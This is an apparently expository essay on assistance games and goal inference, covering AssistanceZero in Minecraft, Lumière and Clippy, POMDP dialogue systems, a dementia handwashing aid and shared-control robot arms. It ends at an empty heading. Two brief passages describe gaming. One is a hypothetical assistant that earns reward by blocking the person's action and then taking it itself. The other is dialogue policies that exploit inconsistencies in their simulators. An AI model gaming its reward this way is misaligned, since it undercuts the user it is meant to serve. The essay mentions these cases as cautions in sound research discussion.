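Laidlaw and colleagues set out to solve a game in which no such list is possible. In their version of Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house out of blocks together, but only the person can see the plan. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 positions, and each holds one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break a block or wait. Both players gain 1 point for each placement or removal that brings the house closer to the plan, and lose 1 point for each that takes it further away.

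The plans came from an earlier project that had asked people to build any house they liked, and the researchers set some aside for testing. An assistant that knows little more than a house's outline can help by digging out the foundation, but it needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to more reward. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but built almost nothing when it couldn't. The table shows averages over 1,000 test games with a simulated person.

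| Assistant | House completed | Person's block actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory of past steps | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, with reward only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

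A block action earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so an action that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is negative when p is below one half, and an untrained assistant is nearly always wrong. Waiting earns 0, so early in training the assistant mainly learns to leave the blocks alone. Once it stops building, it gets no practice at building well. The reward is also noisy because it includes the effects of the person's good and bad moves.

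Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduces this noise, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. Such an assistant can earn reward by stopping the person from placing a block and then placing it itself. They tried more than 20 combinations of changes to PPO, and none produced an assistant that built more than 7.2% of the house.

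### Predicting the house, then planning

AssistanceZero, their own algorithm, separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search, a way of trying out possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. In the Minecraft game, the next state depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on a plan the assistant can't see. The network therefore has four outputs, or "heads", which estimate:

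- how good a choice each assistant action is
- how much reward to expect from now on
- which type of block the plan has at each position
- what the person will do next

To look ahead, the search picks an assistant action, favouring those it has rarely tried, those that have scored well so far and those the network recommends. It draws a human action from the predicted probabilities and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted house. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't reached before, then estimates its value and uses the result to update the scores of the moves that led there. During training, it ran the whole process 100 times for each move.

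After each batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its recommended moves match the search results and its predictions match the actual reward, house and human actions. The assistant never sees the house plan while it plays, but the training program has all the plans and can check the predictions against them. Training ran for about 8.2 million game steps.

The network also avoids handling 10⁴⁰⁰ goals separately by giving ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers. This works because the score adds up block by block. If the house is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, the network can give each material a probability of 0.5 everywhere, which is enough to score the next block. Those probabilities don't show that the blocks will match, so the network has to make new predictions once the person places the first stone block.

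AssistanceZero needed memory of past steps to be useful. In a separate comparison, it built 25.2% of the house with memory and −0.6% without it, meaning that without memory it did slightly more damage than good. It needed search only during training. Once trained, an assistant that followed the network's first recommendation without searching did as well as one that looked ahead. Even with 20 search simulations per move, the assistant ran fast enough for live play on a GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017.

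### Eight models of the person

The simulated person matters as much as the algorithm, because the assistant learns to help whoever it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. They then compared eight human models:

- Two learned to build by maximising reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality.
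- Three imitated the recordings of people working alone, of people with help, or of both.
- Three combined one of these imitators with a search for reward, a method called piKL.

The table shows four of them. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicted the moves of real people building alone, so lower is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
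|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation plus search, all recordings | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models built far too fast and predicted people badly. The imitators predicted moves best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Adding search to the imitators brought their pace close to that of real people, with little loss of accuracy. The researchers had tuned the balance between reward and imitation to get this pace. More weight on reward made the model faster than people, and more weight on imitation made it slower.

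Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst, which is direct evidence that training with a Boltzmann-style model of a person can produce a poor assistant. Assistants trained with the models that combined imitation and search did best, so they used the one in the table for their main comparison. Only five people supplied the recordings, and four of them had played Minecraft before.

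### Tests in simulation and with people

Working alone, this simulated person completed 90.0% of the house with 245 block actions. Working with the AssistanceZero assistant, the person took 179 actions, and together they completed 92.6%. The assistant built 26% of the house.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants trained more like commercial ones. One learned to predict a builder's next move from 10,000 simulated sessions, as a code-completion tool predicts the next line, and acted only when it was confident. The other started from this predictor and learned to imitate the experienced helper in the recordings. Each saved the person only four or five actions and built less than 3% of the house.

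The imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help, although the researchers tried 540 training settings to improve it. They did not train an assistant with RLHF, because raters would have had to judge single moves, such as whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up. The experiment therefore shows that AssistanceZero has an advantage over imitation from little data, but not how it compares with RLHF. AssistanceZero also had the advantage of being tested with the same simulated person it had trained with.

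The human study removed that advantage. Sixteen people each built one house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varied order. The researchers didn't tell participants which assistant they had. The ratings are out of 5, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
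| Imitation-trained | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Human expert | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. Once, the assistant built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Nobody had programmed it to do this. A person is unlikely to break a block that belongs in the house, so the action was strong evidence about the height of the whole wall.

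This study is the best evidence so far that an assistant trained on a large assistance game can help real people. But it took place in a laboratory, and each person built an assigned house in a single session.

### What the game supplied

The researchers had several advantages in Minecraft that someone building an email assistant, for example, would lack. The training program knew the true goal in every game and could score each move exactly. A collection of real houses served as the prior, and the test houses came from the same collection. The researchers' simulator ran about 100 times as fast as Minecraft itself, so the assistant could make millions of mistakes before working with a person. Training an email assistant would require thousands of realistic correspondents whose wishes were known, and a way to score a message that was tactful but late. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that language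 models could both simulate the people and score the messages.

Mistakes also did little harm, because a misplaced block lost one point and either player could remove it. The participants saw their goal as a fixed, transparent blueprint, so they could not be unsure of it or change their minds. Only the participant could see the blueprint, and both players could see everything else.

The assistant also could not ask questions. It learned only by watching, so the study doesn't test whether an assistant trained this way would ask at the right moments, an ability that was one of the theory's main attractions. Allowing questions would add to the computation, because the planner would have to work out what to do after each possible answer.

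### Agreeing on a code

AssistanceZero finds a good response to one fixed human model, but the full game also requires computing the person's policy. In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues addressed the problem of computing both policies for a game of many short rounds. In each round, the person learns the current goal and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both then see the reward. In the standard game, the assistant can't learn from the reward. Even a short round with 10 possible goals and 5 actions for each player has 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible pairs of policies.

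Suppose a person has one of six equally likely tastes and two buttons for calling the assistant, which can bring one of three trays. Tray A suits tastes 1, 2, 4 and 5, tray B suits 1, 2 and 3, and tray C suits 4, 5 and 6. The person and the assistant must agree on which tray each button brings. The best choice is B and C, which covers every taste. A program that starts with the tray that suits the most tastes picks A, and adding B or C then covers only one more taste, for a total of five. With many trays and buttons, this becomes the maximum coverage problem, for which nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the best answer.

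The problem has diminishing returns, since each extra tray adds less when others already cover the same tastes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this property to guarantee that, over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of goals, actions and rounds. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge range of problems that researchers believe are hard. The 63% is a worst-case guarantee, and many games will allow more.

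The hard part is agreeing on the code. If the person's policy is already known, the assistant can quickly find its best response in these one-step rounds by checking which response has the highest expected reward after each human action. Most builders take the shortcut of fixing the human model first, which avoids the part that the new proof shows to be hard.

The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm. After each round, the person must work out a good pair of policies from all the past goals, while changing policy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant only has to record which responses have worked well after each human action. Learning is also slow. The average shortfall from the guaranteed level shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two sides share a codebook beforehand,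 it takes only about 4 times as many.

The sequence of goals must also be fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that if each new goal can depend on what the players did earlier, there are games in which no learning method can catch up with the best fixed pair. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant that changes its user's tastes.

### Understanding a person in one move

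Also in July 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* described games in which an optimal code is easy to compute. The method starts with a hypothetical person who ignores the robot, then takes a robot that expects such a person, and then a person who chooses actions to steer that robot. The real robot interprets what it sees as the behaviour of this last person.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks already stand one on top of the other. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who ignores the robot and wants A will place a block at the side. If they want B, they are equally likely to place it at the side or on top. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for A. If the person places a block at the side, a robot that expects no teaching raises this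 to

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

and so it still adds a block on top, which makes shape B. If the person places a block on top, the robot takes this as proof of B and adds one at the side. A person who wants A can't get it, whatever they do.

The teaching-aware robot reasons that a person who wanted B would have put the block on top, because that removes all doubt. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean A, and is certain after one move, whatever its prior. The paper proves that the resulting pair of policies is optimal for the whole game when every goal has its own signal like this and sending the signal loses no reward. The number of calculations is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions, which is 250 for 10 goals and 5 actions each.

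Few realistic games meet these conditions. Each goal needs at least one action of its own, so there can't be more goals than human actions, but the Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. Signalling a goal must also not reduce the human's reward, but in the paperclip game, someone with a slight preference for staples had to give up a little reward to teach the robot.

The person must also notice why one action is a better signal. In the block example, placing a block on top helps someone who wants B only because the imagined robot sometimes makes mistakes and makes fewer when it is certain. The advantage is 0.44 points when the robot's β is 1, but it shrinks to about 0.0025 points when β is 10, which few people would notice. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person, who acts on any advantage, however small.

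Whether the method helps therefore depends on whether people teach. If the probability of A is 0.2 and people otherwise make no mistakes, the chance of building the wrong shape is as follows.

| Person | Robot that expects no teaching | Robot that expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the robot | 20% | 40% |
| Teaches | 20% | 0% |

When people ignore the robot, designing it to expect teaching doubles the number of mistakes, in line with what Milli and Dragan proved. The paper replies that this design gives users more control, because someone who wants A can always get it from the robot that expects teaching but never from the other robot. This matters more if users can learn the code with practice, which the paper doesn't test on people.

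### How much of the intractability remains

There is still no known method that can efficiently find the exact best policy in every assistance game, even with the person's policy fixed, and computing good policies for both players together remains hard in general. But these worst-case results are little help in predicting how well an approximate method will do on problems with a regular structure, such as building houses. AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to be close to optimal, yet it helped people in a game far too large for any exact method.

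Intractability is therefore a reasonable explanation for the lack of large assistance games before 2025. It is now a weaker explanation for any task with a fast simulator, a measurable goal and enough recordings of people to build a human model. It does not explain why small assistance games were not used outside the laboratory, since Fern and colleagues had used simple approximations to compute useful folder suggestions and door openings years before 2025.

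## Early systems in office software, telephone dialogue and dementia care

Developers were building software that estimated users' goals more than twenty years before the 2016 CIRL paper. Some systems ran in real time on ordinary computers and reached the public.

### Microsoft's Lumière project

In 1993, Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft Research set out to infer what users of office software were trying to do and when they would welcome help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese et al., 2013), first presented in 1998, describes a prototype for Excel.

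An initial study tested whether human experts could work out users' goals and give useful help. Volunteers worked on spreadsheet tasks while experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice. The volunteers thought the advice came from an experimental help system, and the experts didn't know what the tasks were. The experts could work out the volunteers' goals, but it was hard, and they were usually unsure what the goal was and which help would be worth giving.

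Volunteers took advice seriously even when it was wrong, and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts concluded that they had guessed the goal correctly, so they gave more advice of the same kind. In Bayesian terms, they were treating behaviour that they had caused as independent evidence of the goal. With practice they became more cautious and phrased advice conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x".

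The prototype used a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probability depends on those linked to it. It covered about 40 problems that Excel users run into. Experts estimated how likely someone with each problem was to behave in certain ways, such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, or undoing the last step. They also judged how quickly some observations went out of date. For example, a menu search might have a probability of 0.8 for someone with a certain problem, but 0.2 if the search is no longer relevant. If the gap between these figures halves every five user actions, the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after five actions and 0.35 after ten.

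Excel didn't provide usable data on what users were doing, so the researchers needed a special version of it to collect their evidence. They also had to write a small language to turn raw mouse and keyboard events into descriptions like "menu surfing".

Lumière estimated the probability of each problem the user might have and, separately, the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. If the second probability passed a threshold the user had set, a small window appeared with the most likely help topics. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a short apology, and the program did not offer help again until the most likely topics changed.

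Horvitz and colleagues also experimented with setting the threshold by costs and benefits. In its simplest form, suppose that help is worth B to someone who wants it and costs C to someone who doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the program should offer it when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

If a welcome tip saves 30 seconds and an unwelcome one wastes 10, offering a tip saves time on average when the probability that it is welcome exceeds 0.25. For a user who loses 90 seconds of concentration to an unwelcome tip, that threshold rises to 0.75. The prototype had a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more", which let users adjust the threshold without calculating it.

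The group also tried approximating the value of information, which would have let the program ask users about their goals. But the Excel prototype only monitored users' actions and read any questions they typed.

### What the Office Assistant kept

Part of this work shipped in January 1997 as the Office Assistant, an animated character in Microsoft Office 97. The default character was a paperclip, which became known as Clippy. The Office Assistant left out much of what had made Lumière cautious.

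| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office 97 Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Range | about 40 problems | up to thousands of goals in each application |
| Evidence from actions | combinations of events over time | a few simple, recent actions |
| Record of the user's skills | yes | no |
| Typed questions | combined with recent actions | analysed separately |
| Help nobody asked for | when the probability of wanting it passed the user's threshold | tips triggered by simple rules |

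The Bayesian part ran only when the user asked for help. *More about learning from the past*, a Microsoft staff blog post, gives the example of someone who clicked Print, cancelled, and clicked Print again. If that person then clicked on the character, it would suggest help with printing.

The interruptions came from a separate, fairly simple set of rules. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz recalls that the Office team added these rules to bring the character forward with tips. The researchers worried that this would distract people, and hoped that later versions would use their Bayesian method to decide when to step in.

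Under the most notorious rule, the character offered help with writing a letter when someone opened a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, calls this "really the mistake" in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, part of his memoir Hardcore Software. Anyone who accepted got a complicated series of options, most of which went unused.

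The rule probably guessed the goal correctly nearly every time, since someone who types "Dear Anna" is writing a letter. But that person has also shown that they know how to start one. Lumière estimated separately what the user's goal was and whether the user wanted help with it. The rule inferred the second directly from the first, so a better goal model would have made no difference here.

Accounts differ on whether the full Lumière method would have saved the Assistant. According to Sinofsky, Horvitz's side later told *The Economist* that Office had not used enough of the technology. Sinofsky himself thinks the inference "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. Neither side can settle the question, because the Lumière paper doesn't report how often the prototype guessed correctly, even on its 40 problems, and Office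 users never tried the threshold, which didn't ship.

Testing didn't give Microsoft enough warning about the Assistant. Sinofsky remembers extensive testing in several countries, with more praise than most people would now believe. A test session can show whether someone likes a character at first, but it is a poor guide to how they will feel after repeated interruptions. Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in 2001 (Fortune, 2016), and *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019) gives its lifespan as 1996 to 2006.

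The help that users had to request was almost a deployed assistance game under the loosest formal definition. But the Assistant did not model the value of its suggestions, and users decided when it would help.

### Telephone systems that tracked the caller's goal

Telephone dialogue suited a hidden-goal model better, because the system had to handle uncertainty on every turn. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) review about a decade of work on such systems in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*. At the time, speech recognisers got 15% to 30% of words wrong in places like cars and public spaces. Conventional systems followed a flow chart and usually acted on the recogniser's best guess, so they needed special branches to recover from errors.

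The POMDP systems kept a belief over what the caller wanted. If the goal stays the same during the call, and leaving out the record of what each side has already said, the update is roughly

new belief in g ∝ old belief in g × Σ P(o given u) × P(u given g and a)

where g is the caller's goal, a is the system's last question, o is the recogniser's output, and the sum runs over everything, u, that the caller might really have said. The last factor is the human model. With a reward that stood in for the caller's interests, these were assistance POMDPs in all but name. One version earned 20 points for a successful call and lost one for each turn.

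Suppose a caller wants a bus downtown, and the system initially gives equal odds to downtown, Oakland and the airport. The caller says "downtown" twice over a bad line.

| Recogniser's score | Downtown | Airport | Oakland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Second attempt | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.1225 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A system that keeps only the recogniser's best guess gets "airport" and then "Oakland". If a system keeps the whole list and treats the scores as likelihoods, its belief in "downtown" is 0.1225 / 0.1825, or about 0.67, even though "downtown" was never the top guess. Young and colleagues stress that repeating oneself therefore works, as long as the right answer keeps appearing somewhere on the list.

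Real systems were much larger, and even a moderately sized one could have more than 10¹⁰ states. Builders made the update manageable in two main ways. Some grouped goals that could not yet be distinguished from what had been said, and tracked only the most likely groups. Others split the goal into parts, such as the type of venue, the food and the area, and kept a separate belief for each part, which meant ignoring some of the links between them.

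Designers often wrote the human model by hand. A common version assumed that the goal never changes and that callers never contradict it, so "I want a Chinese restaurant" had a probability of zero unless the goal was Chinese food. These assumptions are reasonable for many calls, but if a caller hears that the Chinese restaurants are full and asks for Thai instead, the two requests fit the model only if the system misrecognized one of them.

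Researchers compared three systems in simulated calls about hotels, restaurants and bars in an invented town, with 5,000 calls for each setting. The first acted on the recogniser's best guess, the second tracked a belief but followed hand-written rules, and the third tracked a belief and used a learned policy. All three did equally well when there were few recognition errors. As errors increased, both belief trackers did better than the first system, and the one with the learned policy did best. So a good part of the benefit came from tracking the belief, which helped even without a learned policy.

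### The Pittsburgh bus line

Two POMDP systems then took calls from the public. Carnegie Mellon University ran a telephone line that gave bus times to people in Pittsburgh when no human agents were on duty. In a 2010 challenge, research groups could replace the university's hand-written system with their own, once they had shown that theirs was robust enough. The callers were people who needed a bus, and they used various mobile phones, often in noisy places.

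The results that Young and colleagues plot are mixed, although one passage describes the POMDP systems as consistently better than the hand-written system. The hand-written system succeeded slightly more often when the recogniser made few errors, and both POMDP systems performed better when it made many. This was a strong result for the POMDP systems, because they had been refined very little, while the hand-written system had been refined for years.

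The telephone dialogue work was also much closer to deployment than the laboratory studies of robot arms and Minecraft houses. But the POMDP systems ran only temporarily on an existing service, and in 2013 Young and colleagues thought commercial deployment was "probably still some way off".

Training was one obstacle, because learning a policy for a realistic system took on the order of 100,000 calls, far more than real callers could supply. Builders therefore trained on simulated users, but the learning algorithms were very good at exploiting any inconsistency in the simulator, so a policy could score highly in simulation and then do badly with real callers. Newer methods needed fewer calls, and one group had trained a policy directly with people.

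The reward was a harder problem. A timetable service can't see whether a caller caught the right bus, and callers' own reports aren't reliable. Some say out of politeness that they got everything they wanted, and others say they didn't because they had expected the impossible. Young and colleagues suspected that learning from real users wouldn't work well until machines could measure callers' emotions. Assistance games assume that the person knows the reward, but the builders of these systems also needed a way to learn it from that person.

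Maintenance was also a concern. Young and colleagues list packaging the technology for non-experts in industry as remaining work. They also describe flow charts as expensive to build and fragile in use, which is surely right, but a company responsible for a phone line can check and correct a flow chart more easily than a learned policy. A designer can see from the chart what a caller will hear next and, if a caller complains, find the branch responsible and change it. A learned policy maps a probability distribution over billions of states to an action, so fixing one bad response may mean changing the reward or the simulator and training again, with no guarantee that the other responses will stay the same.

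That argument is stronger against learned policies than against beliefs. A company could have used probabilities to track the caller's goal and still written the responses by hand, as in the simulation's middle system.

### Prompting people with dementia

A handwashing assistant for people with dementia is given the user's goal, whereas assistants for office software and telephone dialogue have to infer it. But it can't directly observe whether someone standing still with soap on their hands has forgotten the next step or is about to reach for the tap.

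COACH, a research system for people with dementia, treated help with handwashing as a POMDP. It used a camera to follow the person's progress at the washbasin and chose between waiting, giving a prompt and calling a caregiver. Gori and colleagues list the features of such tasks that led Fern and colleagues to use a POMDP: the assistant observes the situation imperfectly, outcomes are partly random, objectives conflict, and people differ.

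The objectives conflict sharply here. Prompting at every pause would get the person's hands washed, but it would also take over steps they could have managed alone. Lumière let users set this trade-off with a slider. Someone with fairly advanced dementia may not be able to do that, so the builder or a caregiver has to decide how bad an unnecessary prompt is.

The Boltzmann model also fits poorly, because people with memory loss don't forget less when more is at stake. An assistant that treated a long pause as a deliberate choice might infer that the person didn't want clean hands. The assistant needs to estimate what the person can do at that moment, because their abilities may change from one morning to the next.

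### Why interface designers kept their rules

Gori and colleagues want designers to use decision theory more, but they concede that such work never became a widely used general framework in human-computer interaction. Designers have long preferred hand-written rules, which are simple, transparent and predictable.

Part of the explanation is that the calculations require numbers that designers don't have. Lumière's rule for offering help depends on how disruptive an interruption is to a particular user. Gori and colleagues observe that questions such as when to act or when to ask can usually be answered only with a very good existing description of the user's behaviour. Even with one, systems in the Lumière tradition weigh only the immediate benefits and drawbacks of a step. They don't accept a small loss now to learn something useful for later, and they can't allow for a user doing something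 merely to teach them.

Full decision-theoretic models can do both, but they have their own restrictions. The version Gori and colleagues propose covers one user and one assistant working on a well-defined task, and it fixes in advance what each can do. A fixed set of actions is awkward for office software, where people keep discovering new commands. Gori and colleagues also know of no successful use of POMDPs in the field that solved the POMDP exactly.

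The field is also badly fragmented. Researchers may measure clicks for a recommender but seconds for an adaptive menu, and they describe their assistants in different terms, which makes it hard to reuse or even compare systems. Gori and colleagues propose a shared vocabulary and a software library to address this. These would help researchers build on one another's work, but they wouldn't have stopped the paperclip assistant from interrupting people who were writing letters, and the paper's two worked examples use simulated users.

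One of those examples is BIGPoint, a program that controls the mouse pointer. It keeps a probability for each thing on the screen that the user might be aiming at, updates it with Bayes' rule after every movement, and places the pointer where the user's next movement should reveal the most about the target. Mainstream operating systems instead use a fixed formula that converts hand movement into pointer movement without estimating the target, so the user does all the aiming. Gori and colleagues say the formula has succeeded because it is extremely simple to implement and because it always responds in the same way, so people quickly get used to it. With BIGPoint, the same hand movement can send the pointer to different places, depending on the probabilities at the time.

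## Robot arms that infer the user's goal

Steering a robot arm is like steering a mouse pointer, but slower and more tiring. A joystick has too few controls for all the arm's joints, so the user has to keep switching modes, for example from moving the hand across the table to raising it and then to turning the wrist. A program that knew which object the user wanted could do most of the steering.

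Robot arms that infer the user's goal look like a good case for an assistance game. A table holds only a few objects, people usually know which one they want, and every push of the joystick is evidence of which one it is. Engineers have also had a long time to work on the problem. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues trace shared control to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where the first systems for space station work inferred the task from the operator's inputs.

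### From joystick to movement

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, describe a popular method called *policy blending*. The robot repeats four steps as the user steers:

1. The user pushes the joystick, which gives a command U.
2. The program works out how probable it is that the user wants each object.
3. It picks the most probable object and plans the next movement, P, towards it.
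4. The arm moves by (1 − α)U + αP, where α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the program's share of the control.

For the second step, the program assumes that people take roughly efficient paths. An object becomes less probable the further out of their way the user must have gone if that object is the goal:

P(goal given path) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the hand's current position, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. Suppose a tea tin and a coffee tin are each 10 units from the robot's hand, and cost is distance. The user moves the hand 4 units, leaving it 6.5 units from the tea and 9 from the coffee. The detour is 4 + 6.5 − 10 = 0.5 if the user wants tea and 4 + 9 − 10 = 3 if they want coffee. Starting from even odds, tea is now e^2.5, or about 12, times as likely as coffee, which gives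 it a probability of 0.92.

Not everyone steers the way this model expects. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that some people headed straight for an object while others moved along one axis at a time, which looks like a detour whatever the goal. A robot could learn each person's style from examples. But if it helps forcefully while still learning and guesses wrong, its examples will show the user struggling against it.

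Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, propose that α should rise with the program's confidence in its prediction, but how fast it should rise is a design choice. They compared a timid setting with an aggressive one on a household robot called HERB. Users preferred aggressive help with tasks very hard to do by joystick, and timid help when the robot had guessed wrong. On easy tasks, some liked the small gain in speed and others wanted to stay in control. They concluded that the right α also depends on the user. These findings are hard to turn into a rule, because the robot usually doesn't detect when it has guessed wrong.

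### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending does little while the program is unsure, and on a cluttered table it may stay unsure until the hand has nearly arrived. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, looked for a way to help during that time. They modelled the task as a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden, which makes it an assistance POMDP. Their human model is a person who steers roughly efficiently towards one object and takes no account of the robot's help. The program scores each possible movement by averaging over all the goals:

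expected cost of a movement = Σ b(g) × Q_g(movement)

Here b(g) is the current probability of goal g, and Q_g is the cost of making that movement and then finishing the task as well as possible if g is the goal. The cost also rises with the square of the difference between the robot's movement and the joystick command, which keeps the movement close to what the user asked for.

Suppose the two tins are 30 cm ahead of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the program has no information about which one the user wants. Moving 1 cm forward brings the hand about 0.95 cm closer to both. Moving 1 cm left brings it about 0.32 cm closer to one and takes it about 0.32 cm further from the other, so there is no average gain. The program therefore helps move the hand forward, while a blending system with no confidence in either tin would give no help. Once the hand is directly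 between the tins, no movement brings it closer to both, and the user has to decide.

The program updates its estimate of the user's goal from the joystick input alone. If it also used the arm's position, it would count its own steering towards a tin as evidence that the user wanted that tin. The experts in the Lumière study made the same mistake with their own advice.

Javdani and colleagues could not solve the POMDP exactly, so they used an approximation called *hindsight optimisation*, which assumes that the goal will be revealed after the next step. The program can then work out the cost for each goal separately and average the results, which is fast enough for a moving arm. Fern and colleagues' door-opener chose its actions under the same assumption.

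A robot using the shortcut never acts just to gather information. Such an action is a short-term loss that helps only by improving later decisions, and the formula already treats every later decision as perfect. Suppose the robot could pause for one second to see which way the user steers, and that carrying on without pausing has a 50% chance of leading to a five-second correction. Pausing saves 1.5 seconds on average. The formula leaves out the correction because it treats the goal as known by then, so it counts only the lost second.

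Javdani and colleagues argue that this suits a joystick, because the user is constantly steering and so provides the information anyway. They also expect that people would get frustrated if the robot kept questioning them. Both points are reasonable, but the resulting assistant would never ask "tea or coffee?", even when a one-word answer would save a long detour.

### Faster, but not better liked

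Javdani and colleagues compared their system with a blending system in a study with ten people, all experienced with robots. Each person used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with each system. The blending system gave no help until the robot's hand came within a set distance of an object, while the new system helped from the start.

People were significantly faster and used significantly less joystick input with the new system. But they leaned toward blending, with an average rating of 2.90 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new system). They also gave blending a higher score for whether they would like to use it, 4.90 out of 7 compared with 4.10 for the new system. Neither result was statistically significant, but the researchers had expected people to prefer the new system, since earlier studies had found that people like assistance that makes them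 faster.

The participants knew they were faster with the new system, but one wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own." Some who preferred the new system let the arm move mostly on its own and only occasionally pushed it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the arm, though one of them still finished sooner with the new system than with blending.

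The hidden goal in this model covered only which object the person wanted. Some participants also cared about how the arm got there and who was steering, but the program could not represent those wishes. It treated a push against the arm as evidence about the object, when the person may have meant "let me do it". Javdani and colleagues suggest learning a separate cost function for each user, which would also require a human model that can distinguish these two meanings.

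### When the user changes their mind

Javdani and colleagues' model also assumes that the goal stays the same until the arm reaches it. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, analyze what happens when the goal changes. They treat the robot and its assistance as one system that the user has to control, and study how that system responds to any input, without assuming anything about how people behave.

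If one takes logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a sum. Leaving out the rescaling that makes probabilities add up to one,

log-probability now = log-probability before + evidence from the latest input

Control engineers call this a pure integrator, a running total in which old inputs keep their full weight. If the user steers steadily towards one object, the total grows without limit.

Suppose each push towards the tea tin triples the odds that the user wants tea, and each push towards the coffee tin divides them by three. After 10 pushes towards the tea, the odds have gone from even to about 59,000 to 1. If the user then notices that the tin is empty and decides on coffee, it takes 10 pushes towards the coffee to return to even odds, and until then the assistance favours the tea. After 100 pushes towards the tea, it would take 100 towards the coffee. The lag has no upper limit because it grows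 with the time the user spent pursuing the first goal, and it is longest for a user who has been perfectly clear about that goal.

Aronson and Short propose multiplying the old log-probability by a number k, slightly below 1, before adding the new evidence. If k is 0.9 in this example, seven pushes towards the coffee are always enough to make it the more likely goal, however long the user had been heading for the tea. But the old evidence also loses weight while the user rests, so someone who pauses halfway to the tin loses some of the help. A POMDP could get a similar effect by giving the goal a small chance of changing at every step. Aronson and Short leave tests with users to future work.

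Their analysis also shows that assistance can limit where the arm goes. In one version, the joystick serves only as evidence about the goal, as in the "guided autonomy" condition of their bubble game. While the hand is away from the objects, the assistance pulls it towards the region between them, whatever the user does. Once there, the hand heads for the average of the objects' positions, weighted by how likely each object is to be the goal. With the tea at 0 cm, the coffee at 20 cm and a probability of 0.75 for tea, it settles 5 cm from the tea.

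The user can move the hand to any point between the tins, but only by raising and lowering the probabilities the robot assigns to each goal. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control, and suggest that this indirect control may be why people are dissatisfied with assistance that improves their results. Javdani and colleagues penalize the robot for departing from the joystick command, which reduces the effect, but the robot's belief about the user's goal still lags.

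### How much help disabled users want

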